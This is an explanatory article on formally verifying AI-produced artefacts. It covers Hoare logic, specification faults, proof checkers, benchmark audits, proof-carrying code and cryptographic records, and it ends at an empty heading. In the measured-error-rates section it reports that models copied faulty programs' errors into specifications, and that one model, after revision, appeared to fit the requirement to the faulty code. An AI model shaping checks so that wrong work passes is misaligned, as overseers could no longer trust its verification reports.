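# Formal verification, runtime enforcement and cryptographic records for AI outputs: what can and cannot be proved

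## What it means to audit an AI output, and what a proof is

Auditing an AI output means checking it without relying on the word of the system or company that produced it. Auditors check artefacts, meaning anything a model produces that someone can examine, such as a program, a mathematical proof, an answer, a file or a proposed action. For some artefacts, an auditor can go beyond opinion by using logic to prove that a program obeys a rule on every possible input, or cryptography to detect whether anyone has edited a record since it was created. Computer scientists have worked on such methods for more than half a century, mostly for small and critical pieces of software. Interest has widened because AI models now produce artefacts faster than people can read them.

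### Why human review has fallen behind

Software companies have long relied on code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the number of proposed changes had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. This is only weak evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because the count misses defects that nobody has noticed yet.

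*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure at a much larger firm. Changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Both companies turned to automated reviewers. In one stage of Meta's system, a language model reads the change, looks for warning signs and rates its confidence, and the change needs at least 8 out of 10 to pass without human review. This may work well for routine changes, but the rating is still one model's assessment of code that another model may have written. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM forbids any human review of its agents' code.

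Mathematicians face the problem in a more extreme form. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so instead of a paper Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. No referee could read that much, but the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct within about a day.

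### Three questions for an auditor

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to rewrite the code that works out customers' refunds. An auditor might want to know any of the following:

- Does the artefact have a stated property? For example, can the new code ever refund more than the customer paid?
- Did the system's actions stay within its policy? While it worked, did the agent open only the files it had permission to open, and did it leave the live customer database alone?
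- Is the record the unaltered output of the stated model? An auditor who arrives six months later sees only a log. Someone may have edited it, or a cheaper model than the one in the contract may have done the work.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The refund code may be correct even though the agent copied the customer database to an outside server before writing it. A completely genuine log may still contain a wrong answer.

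### How to state a claim about a program

Nobody can prove an answer to an English question such as "Can the code refund too much?" until someone writes a specification. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of the requirements an artefact or system must satisfy. Formal verification means proving by logic that the artefact satisfies its specification for every input the specification covers.

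The usual form for such a claim dates from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules for reasoning about programs line by line. In today's notation the claim looks like this:

`{P} C {Q}`

C is the program. P, the precondition, describes the variables before C runs, and Q, the postcondition, describes them afterwards. The claim means: if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. Here is a one-line refund program in that form, with all amounts in whole cents:

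`{fee ≥ 0} refund := paid − fee {refund ≤ paid}`

The sign := means that the computer works out the value on the right and stores it under the name on the left. Hoare's rule for such a line is that whatever must be true of the variable afterwards must be true of the expression on the right beforehand. Replacing "refund" with "paid − fee" in the postcondition, refund ≤ paid, gives paid − fee ≤ paid, which is true whenever the fee is zero or more. The precondition guarantees this, so the proof is complete for every price and every fee that the precondition allows.

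The specification also omits the requirement that a refund be at least zero. If the fee is larger than the payment, the refund is negative and the customer owes the company money, but the program still satisfies its specification. This is a specification gap, a difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted.

The condition "and C finishes" also matters. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves in twelve lines that the postcondition, r < y and x = r + y × q, holds when the loop ends. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever and never gives an answer, but the proof is still valid because it covers only runs that end. Proving that a program ends takes a further argument, which typically identifies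 a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever.

Hoare's original rules covered only a small class of programs. Apt and Olderog trace how he and others extended the logic over the next fifty years.

### Checking a proof and finding one

Every line of the division proof is justified either as an instance of a known axiom or lemma, or as following from earlier lines by a named rule. Checking a line means comparing its shape with the shape of the rule, which a computer can do without understanding division. A proof checker is a program that checks each line of a finished proof this way, then accepts or rejects the proof. Its small core, the kernel, applies the rules of the logic.

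Finding the proof takes more than comparing shapes. The division proof works because Hoare saw that the equation x = r + y × q is true before the first subtraction and stays true after each round, and somebody has to think of that equation. Proving real software correct can take enormous labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Its proof of correctness took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

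Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A proof checker avoids this obstacle because it only examines the proof it is given, as Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues explain in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. A rejected or missing proof therefore does not show that the program is wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model that newer ones have since overtaken, write 189 small programs and then try up to 50 times to prove each one correct. It succeeded for 29. Another 113 passed all their tests, but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so whether they are correct remained unknown.

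This lopsidedness makes proofs attractive for AI outputs, because nobody has to trust a proof's author. As Kleppmann points out, if a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model must try again. Models have also become far better at the hard part. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, some 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the argument out in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares this with an old rule of thumb of forty hours of human work to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have needed 132,800 person-hours.

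Checking can be quick even for a very large proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a collection of results compiled by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, lists an independently written checker that accepted the full exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Alpöge had spent months working on the proof with Claude. The checker only returns a verdict, so mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true will still have to extract the ideas from the code.

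### What a test shows and what a proof shows

Most programmers test their code by running it on some inputs and looking at the results, instead of proving it correct. If a fraction ε of all inputs triggers a bug and a tester picks k inputs at random, the chance that every test passes is (1 − ε)^k. For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, a run of 1,000 tests misses it about 90% of the time, as Amrollahi and colleagues calculate. Reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% takes roughly 30,000 tests. Good testers do better by deliberately choosing awkward inputs, but that helps only with the kinds of bug they have thought of.

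One bug of this sort remained in Java's standard library for nearly a decade. The library's binary search, a routine for finding an entry in a sorted list, computed the midpoint between two positions as (lo + hi) / 2. On an extremely long list, the sum can exceed the largest number the variable can hold and wrap round to a negative number. The tests had never used a list long enough to cause this.

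A proof would have exposed the bug only if it had started from correct assumptions about the machine's arithmetic. Hoare noted that when a sum exceeds the largest number a computer can represent, the program may stop, the result may stay at the maximum, or it may wrap round. A proof that assumed the unlimited whole numbers of ordinary mathematics would have wrongly shown the faulty line to be correct.

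Tests therefore keep some advantages. A test exercises the real program on the real machine, including any faults in the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions), and a single failure is conclusive evidence that something is wrong. A proof covers every input, but it depends on a trusted base, which is everything the guarantee assumes to work correctly but does not establish. For a verified program, this usually includes the kernel of the proof checker, the assumptions about arithmetic, the compiler and the hardware. Faults in the trusted base do occur. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers on the same proof, in the hope that they do not share a bug, and the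 Riemann proof was checked this way.

### Claims about an output and claims about the world

A producer can deliver a proof together with the artefact. Computer scientists first worked out this idea for programs and called it proof-carrying code. More generally, a certificate is data shipped with an artefact that lets a third party check a stated property without trusting the producer. It is hard to find a property that is both checkable and worth knowing, especially when the artefact is an answer in ordinary language.

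Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes two kinds of verification. Computational verification establishes that the output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. Semantic verification would establish that the output is right about the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief is sound. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, because semantic verification would first require a formal description of the world.

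Koomullil gives the example of a program that advises doctors. It recommends a drug, splits the recommendation into single claims and reports 95% support for them in the documents it retrieved. One claim is that the patient's kidney function lies within the range the drug allows. The official drug label, which the program also retrieved, contradicts this, but a score that counts only support does not reflect the contradiction. Koomullil proposes to count contradictions as well and to block the answer if their weight passes a threshold. A proof checker can confirm that the program added up the weights correctly and applied the threshold.

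The proof cannot confirm that the label really contradicts the claim, because that verdict comes from a language model that has read both. A judgement that a proof takes as given is called an oracle. If the model misreads the label, the certificate still passes every check and the patient may still get the wrong drug. Koomullil has each certificate list its oracles by name, so that an auditor can ask how often each one is right. The list is more useful than a bare confidence score because it shows where the certificate could be wrong, but the certificate's reliability still depends on measurements of the model's accuracy.

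The problem is much smaller in mathematics. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), human judgement is needed mainly to decide whether the formal statement means what number theorists mean by the hypothesis. Experts had carefully vetted that statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the same one. Nobody has a formal statement of "this patient has this disease" to check a diagnosis against.

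### Hashes and signatures

Auditors need two tools from cryptography to answer questions about records. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. An auditor who kept the digest of a log in January can compute it again in June to see whether the file has changed. Sutherland's page reports that a matching SHA-256 digest showed that a file stating the theorems was the same as one another group had published.

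The method assumes that nobody can construct two different files with the same digest. Koomullil lists this assumption among the conditions of a certificate.

Digital signatures help identify who produced a file, which a digest does not reveal. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Software computes a signature from the private key and the file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file and came from the private key. Anyone who steals the private key can sign just as convincingly as its owner. The owner can also sign a false statement, and the signature will still pass because the check does not test whether the contents are true.

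## How a requirement becomes a specification, and how it goes wrong

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. People, or AI models working for them, have to judge that. Both make mistakes even on tasks that look simple, such as sorting a list of numbers, where everyone knows what the result should look like.

### From a wish to a formal statement

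The wish is "write a function that sorts a list of numbers". The author of the specification first decides what goes in and what comes out, in this case a list of whole numbers each time. The precondition comes next. A sorting function should cope with every list, including the empty one, so the author demands nothing of the input. The postcondition takes more thought. A natural first attempt is that the output is ascending:

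`for all positions i < j in the output: output[i] ≤ output[j]`

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items that could be in the wrong order. This mistake is easy to make. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how programmers tell AI models what they want, recommends moving from a few example tests to general properties that a tool checks on thousands of random inputs. Its sample property for sorting only compares neighbouring items in the result. The empty-list program would pass every one of those checks, although it would fail the two example tests that the essay prints just above the property.

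The specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every number occurs exactly as often in both. If the output only had to be as long as the input, the program could return [0, 0, 0] for any list of three. If it only had to contain the same set of values, the program could turn [1, 2, 2] into [1, 1, 2]. For whole numbers, the ordering and permutation clauses together allow exactly one output for each input, because the smallest value must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

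*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly harder variant, a function that sorts only the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, so [5, 8, 9, 2, 7, 1] becomes [2, 8, 9, 5, 7, 1]. The specification needs one clause requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, another requiring the items at all other positions to stay put, and a third requiring the sorted items to be in ascending order. Without the permutation clause, [0, 8, 9, 0, 7, 1] would also pass.

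Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out runtime errors and memory layout. Even a complete description of inputs and outputs is silent on a good deal that users care about:

- Order of equal items. Two equal numbers are interchangeable, but two refunds of $20 are not. If a shop sorts its refunds by amount, the two clauses allow either one to come first, which could upset a report that relies on date order within each amount.
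- Running time. A program could try every ordering of the list until it hits on an ascending one. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings.
- Memory. The function may overwrite the original list, or use far more space than the machine has.
- Leakage through timing. Some sorting methods finish sooner when the list is nearly in order already, so anyone who can time the function on secret data learns something about the data.

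An author can add clauses for all of these. Clauses about time and leakage also require a formal step-counting model of the machine, which makes the specification much longer.

### Common faults

The empty-list program passes because of a missing clause. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in which a language model had to specify a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a method that turned "b" into "Q" would pass. The specification was also too strict, because its precondition ruled out characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The verification tool accepted the specification without an error.

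A vacuous statement is true only because its assumption can never hold. Suppose someone writing the sorting specification wants to say that all positions lie within the list, and writes the precondition "every natural number i is less than the length of the list". No finite list meets this condition, so every program satisfies the specification. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a real case from an audit of five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. One problem described N as the smallest period of a word, the shortest distance after which it repeats, by ruling out every smaller number as a period. Those smaller numbers included zero, but every word trivially repeats after zero letters. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could solve the problem without doing any combinatorics.

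Wrong definitions are harder to spot because the formula looks right. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If an author defines "ascending" as output[j] − output[i] ≥ 0, every list of natural numbers satisfies the condition, including [3, 1, 2]. Division by zero also gives zero in Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists similar errors in a well-known set of competition problems, such as a goal stated only for non-negative numbers when the original covers all real numbers.

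A specification can also restate the implementation. If the specification for a quicksort is "the output equals what this quicksort returns", the proof is immediate, and a bug that drops duplicates becomes part of the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it. When also given the written requirement, which builds the figure up layer by layer, the model defined the count the same way. That version was probably more faithful, but the verifier rejected it because it could not prove automatically that the layers add up to the formula. The formula is correct, but the verifier would also have accepted a copy of a wrong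 one.

Sometimes the specification is fine but the proof concerns a simplified copy of the program. To prove something about a Python function, people often rewrite it in Lean and prove it about the rewrite. If the Lean version of a sorting function builds new lists while the Python version rearranges a block of memory, the proof cannot rule out bugs in the rearranging. Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) introduce *VeriBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents translate Python into Lean, and point out that even a perfect result would not certify the original Python. Someone would still have to check that the two versions behave the same way, for example by running both on the same inputs or by proving that the translation preserves behaviour.

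The requirement itself may also be wrong. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, stated the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean. Seven of the papers omitted an assumption, and the published theorem is false without it. Most of the omissions were trivial. In one case, an upper bound contains the logarithm of a quantity that can equal 1, which makes the bound zero even though the quantity it bounds is positive.

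### How people test specifications

The simplest way to test a specification is to try it on right and wrong answers. A good sorting specification accepts [1, 2, 2] as the output for [2, 1, 2] and rejects both [] and [1, 1, 2]. To get many wrong answers, researchers mutate a correct program, for instance by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and collect the outputs that change. *SpecRL* (2026) instead has a language model suggest plausible errors, such as off-by-one results, and scores a specification by the share of these errors it rejects.

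These tests catch faults that verification misses. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) covers 110 small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote a postcondition so weak that the program verified but the tests failed. Four other programs had preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were too strong. Tests that ought to fail exposed these errors, and the model then corrected all four.

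Whether a specification passes a completeness test depends on the quality of the wrong answers, or mutants, used to test it. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) compares mutants made by fixed rules with mutants made by a language model. In some settings, about a fifth of the specifications that looked complete against one kind of mutant were incomplete against the other.

Yang and colleagues built a stricter test, in which a model must prove that a specification accepts each correct answer. They used 164 small programming problems, with an average of 756 correct input-output pairs and ten wrong ones for each. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six models, produced 46 specifications that passed, or 28%. The other 72% were not necessarily wrong. Only 50 of the experts' own specifications passed when tested on the correct pairs, because the model doing the proving often failed to find a proof.

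Another way to check a specification is to prove consequences that should follow from it. From a correct sorting specification, one can prove that the first item of the output is no larger than any item of the input. One can't prove this from a specification that only requires the output to be in ascending order, and the failed attempt would point to the missing requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a large collection of mathematical problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains, contains 2,144 sanity checks of this kind and 608 basic facts about new definitions, which together make up 36% of its statements.

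A prover can also test the statement by trying to prove its negation. If it succeeds on a theorem that mathematicians know to be true, the formal version must be wrong. A very short proof of a famous open problem also suggests an error in the formal version. DeepMind's system AlphaProof regularly attempts both proofs and disproofs across the collection, and the results mostly reveal mistakes in the statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks that needed less computation on about 10,000 problem statements and found 398 machine-checked defects, including 79 counterexamples. There are fewer than 398 separate mistakes, because many statements appear in several versions of the same collection and half the defects come from one collection's improper use of axioms.

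It can be hard to tell whether a prover has benefited from a faulty statement. In late 2025 the AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it did so by using a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended. The statement came from *Formal Conjectures*, which acknowledges an unintended extra assumption but reports that the proof did not rely on it.

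### Comparison with an expert's specification

If an expert has already specified a program, a reviewer can compare a model's attempt with the expert's. VeriBench tests AI agents this way. It has 884 tasks, of which 602 form the core and 282 come from fields such as cryptography, aerospace and medical devices. The conference listing of *VeriBench* gives 452 tasks, with the same 282 specialised tasks but a smaller core. Each task pairs a Python function with a reference file in Lean, which an AI model drafted and a person revised. The agent sees only the Python and must write a Lean version of the program, with tests, theorems and proofs.

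The security tasks in Stanford's *VeriBench* show how much depends on choosing the right theorem. They include 227 pairs of a vulnerable function and a safe one. In one pair described on the launch page, both functions copy one block of bytes into another, but only the safe one checks that the source fits. The important theorem is that whenever the copy succeeds, the source is no longer than the destination. A function that always reports success passes the unit tests but violates this theorem. When people reviewed the draft reference files, they usually found two kinds of problem: the same theorem under two names, and theorems that are true of any program.

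Miranda and colleagues score an agent's skill by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1 and taking the cube root. The numbers are the share of its files that Lean accepts as well-formed, the share of its stated theorems that it proves, and how closely those theorems match the reference. With an ordinary average, well-formed files could make up for irrelevant theorems, but in a product any value near zero lowers the score sharply. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, got the highest score, (1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) = 0.289. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, also produced only well-formed files, and its theorems matched the reference at 0.098. The highest match for any system was 0.156.

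These results come from 176 reference files in the core, and both companies have since released stronger models. The match score is the median of three ratings by a language model, so it is only a rough measure. A different AI judge agreed moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.61), but nobody has calibrated the judge that produced these scores. That judge rated equivalence to the reference, so an agent that proved useful theorems missing from the reference could still score badly. Only about 57% of the theorems in the reference files have complete proofs, so some of the others may be false. The low scores are therefore better evidence that agents and experts choose different theorems than that the agents' theorems are worthless.

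### Comparison with a running system

Most existing software has no expert specification, but its behaviour can be recorded. Engineers at the database company MongoDB have checked formal models against recordings of their software. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) cites this work as a precedent for its own tests of specifications written by AI models. Its companion study, *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, July 2026), applied the method to the payment software of Dubray's own restaurant. That software has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the servers of the payment company Finix in agreement.

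Dubray gave seven AI models about 3,000 lines of source code and asked for a specification that works out the register's next state from its current state and an action, such as a card tap or a cancellation. A script then replayed 101 recorded steps and compared each result with what the real code had done. To check the test itself, Dubray first ran it on hand-written specifications, which reproduced all 101 steps. When he removed either of two special rules, exactly three steps failed.

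Each model wrote five specifications in each of three formats. In the simplest format, an ordinary function from state and action to next state, the models' averages ranged from 87.7% to 100%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% in all three formats. The format greatly affected weaker models' scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95.8% in the simplest format and 0% in a more elaborate one, where its specifications never ran properly. Some errors were systematic. Mistral's largest model left out the rule that rejects a card approval for less than the full bill in all five of its specifications in the simplest format.

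A perfect score means that the specification describes what the code does, including its bugs. To look for bugs, Dubray needed requirements from outside the replay, such as "never lose a charge". Formally, the system must never reach a state in which Finix has taken the money, the register shows the payment as declined or cancelled, and there is neither a payment record nor a note that would let the system recover it later. He used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. The checker, the modelling work and test runs together revealed seven gaps. In the most serious, an employee cancels while the request for payment is still on its way to Finix. The customer can still tap a card, and the register gets no notice of the charge. In two other runs, the unmodified software marked a $21.80 order as paid after charging $16.80.

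The recordings came from an emulator, a stand-in for Finix's service that shared its origins with the payment code. One experiment with Finix's real test service showed that its error message for a duplicate payment has a different format from the one built into both the code and the emulator. Because of this mismatch, one of the software's recovery procedures could never have started. Replaying the recordings could not have uncovered the problem, because they contained the same mistake as the code.

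### Measured error rates

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether models specify what people asked for. They gave three models 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, each with the contest's description of the task, without telling them that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification of the task should make verification fail, so the researchers could look for specifications that the wrong programs passed.

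| Specification for an incorrect program | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not well-formed | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Faithful, and the program fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but the program fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Copies the program's error, so the program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak, so the program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |

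Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was well-formed and faithful. The true share may be higher, particularly for GPT-5.5, whose more complicated specifications often could not be classified. The models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The two rows in which the program passes are the most worrying, because the user would see a wrong program pass verification. They account for 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%, and in 60% of those cases the model copied the program's mistake into the specification. Letting the models revise their work using the verifier's feedback raised the overall share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and then got worse, which suggests it was adjusting the requirement to fit the faulty code.

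Most errors in model-written specifications are visible. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examines 1,652 errors in specifications for VeriFast, another program verifier. Of these, 23% stopped the file from compiling and 6% were errors of logic. The other 71% were practical errors, typically too little guidance for the tool to complete the proof.

Experts wrote most of the mathematical translations that researchers have audited most closely. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol check the statements, and the models found mistakes in 11. Nobody has reported another since the team corrected them and released the collection. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had small shifts in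 meaning that left the problem at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could have given a prover credit it had not earned.

### Is the risk manageable?

Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from proofs to specifications as AI takes over the proving. He thinks models can help by translating between formal and everyday language, and he calls the danger of losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk". He is optimistic mainly because writing a specification takes far less time than writing a proof by hand. *The Specification Spectrum* is more pessimistic, arguing that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Miranda and colleagues conclude from VeriBench that stating the right theorems is at least as serious a bottleneck as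 proving them.

Part of the disagreement arises because people compare writing a specification with different tasks. A specification can be much easier to write than a proof but still harder to write than the program. The difficulty also depends on how much the specification has to cover. An author can see what a one-line rule means by reading it, such as a rule that a refund never exceeds the payment, but can't be as sure about a full description of a payment system.

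The best support for Kleppmann's view comes from mathematics, where experts can vet a theorem's statement separately from its proof, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only technical details such as notation, so the company did not choose the wording of its own claim. The errors in the *Annals* collection also suggest that AI audits can catch much of what human reviewers miss.

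Business software rarely has a public statement of its requirements that experts have already checked, and some requirements are not written down anywhere. Dubray's first repair of the payment system issued automatic refunds when a card covered only part of the bill. He withdrew that feature because the register has no refund permissions for individual employees, so every employee would have been able to issue refunds. The rule that not every employee may do so was in neither the code nor the formal model, and a more accurate translation of either would not have supplied it.

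## Programs and theorems delivered with their proofs

Once people agree on a specification, a program's author still has to convince whoever will run the program that it meets the specification. One way is to send a proof with the code.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s many operating systems let applications run small programs inside the system's core, because this was fast. A faulty or malicious program there could bring down the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that each such program should come with a formal proof of its safety. In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the general method, which involves a consumer who runs the code and a producer who supplies it:

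1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations the code may perform and their conditions, such as which memory addresses it may read, and it fixes what must be true when the code starts and when it ends.
2. The producer writes the code and attaches an invariant to each loop, meaning a statement that is true every time the loop comes round, like the equation x = r + y × q in Hoare's division program. A fixed procedure turns the code, the invariants and the policy into a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends off the code, the invariants and the proof.
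3. The consumer computes the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof is a proof of exactly that formula. If it is, the consumer can run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

The consumer has to recompute the formula because a dishonest producer could otherwise attach a valid proof about harmless code to a dangerous program. The method needs no signature, because if someone tampers with the package in transit, either the check fails or the altered program also obeys the policy. The consumer must still trust the policy, the procedure that computes the formula, and the proof checker, which in its simplest form took a couple of pages of code.

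Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The usual filters ran in an interpreter that checked every memory access as it happened. Hand-written machine code with a proof attached ran ten times faster, because the consumer had checked its memory accesses once, in advance.

These proofs covered much less than full correctness. Necula's main example adds up the numbers in a list, and the proof shows that the program reads only valid memory and returns an integer, but not that the integer is the sum. To keep the example simple, Necula ignored overflow in the addition. He doubted that this method of proof would scale to programs of realistic size, mainly because finding invariants is so hard, and hoped that compilers would produce the proofs instead.

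### The absolute-value function

Even a one-line program shows why overflow matters. Programmers now usually speak of proof obligations, which are the formulas someone has to prove to show that a program meets its specification. Take a function that returns the absolute value of x:

`if x < 0 then r := −x else r := x`

The specification has no precondition, and its postcondition is r ≥ 0. Applying Hoare's assignment rule to each branch gives two obligations:

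- if x < 0, then −x ≥ 0
- if x ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0

The second is true as it stands. For the first, subtracting x from both sides of x < 0 gives 0 < −x, so −x is certainly at least zero. In Lean, the function and its proof look like this:

```
def absVal (x : Int) : Int := if x < 0 then -x else x

theorem absVal_nonneg (x : Int) : 0 ≤ absVal x := by
  unfold absVal
  split <;> omega
```

`Int` is Lean's type of whole numbers with no upper or lower limit. The command `split` separates the two branches, and `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, proves both obligations.

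Most processors work with numbers of a fixed size. A signed 32-bit variable holds values from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1, or −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest negative number has no positive counterpart. Negating it should give 2^31, which is one too large. On a machine where results wrap round, the variable then holds 2^31 − 2^32 = −2^31, and the "absolute value" of −2,147,483,648 is −2,147,483,648. If wrap(n) stands for what the variable holds after the machine computes n, the first obligation becomes:

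- if −2^31 ≤ x < 0, then wrap(−x) ≥ 0

This is true for every x in the range except −2^31. The Lean proof contains no error, but it is about arithmetic that the machine does not use. It would apply to a Python program, because Python's integers have no fixed size.

The programmer can fix the function by returning the result in a wider type or by adding the precondition x > −2^31. With the precondition, everyone who calls the function must also show that they never pass it −2^31.

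### Solvers and interactive provers

Two kinds of tools handle such obligations. In solver-based tools, such as Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), a program called an SMT solver looks for the proof. In interactive provers, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or an AI model must supply the proof.

An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true. To prove an obligation, the tool uses the solver to search for a counterexample, in this case a number x with x < 0 and −x < 0. If the solver establishes that there is none, the obligation is proved. If it finds one, as it would with −2^31 in the 32-bit version, the program or the specification needs changing. The solver may also run out of time, in which case the obligation is neither proved nor disproved.

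Users of solver-based tools mostly supply hints. The Dafny project's blog gives the example of a program that finds the whole-number square root of N. It starts with r = 0 and adds 1 to r as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. Dafny cannot prove the postcondition r² ≤ N < (r + 1)² unaided, but succeeds once the user adds the invariant r² ≤ N. The invariant is true at the start because 0 ≤ N. Each round begins only if (r + 1)² ≤ N, so the invariant is still true after r increases by 1. When the loop stops, its condition is false, which gives the other half of the postcondition, N < (r + 1)².

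Until someone adds the invariant, the user sees only that verification has failed. The failure message does not show whether the specification is wrong, the program is wrong, or both are right and the solver needs a hint.

In Lean, the author writes the proof as a series of commands like `split` and `omega`, and the kernel checks the result. A failed attempt shows the exact statement still to be proved, which is more informative, but the author has to write far more. The Dafny blog cites CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct in Coq, with eight times as many lines of proof as compiler code.

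Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that when a program passes Verus, the recipient gets a solver's verdict that nobody can check again outside Verus. A Lean proof is a file that anyone can recheck, and in this respect it is closer to what Necula had in mind. However, the paper's own tool first translates Rust programs into Lean, so the recipient has to trust that translation as well.

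*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches to show that controlled physical systems stay out of danger. In one example, the system starts near the origin and must never enter a forbidden disc. An AI model proposed a steering rule and a circle around the starting region as a boundary, which left four obligations to prove. SMT solvers proved three of them within 30 seconds each. The fourth was to show that the motion always pushes the system back inside when it reaches the circle. Its formula contains a cosine, which only one of the solvers could handle under the conditions of the problem, and that solver ran out of time. An AI agent then proved the obligation in Lean on its third attempt, after naming a lemma that does not exist in the first and misusing an argument in the second. LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 problems, including 22 whose obligations the solvers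 could not all settle by themselves.

### How an AI model writes the proof

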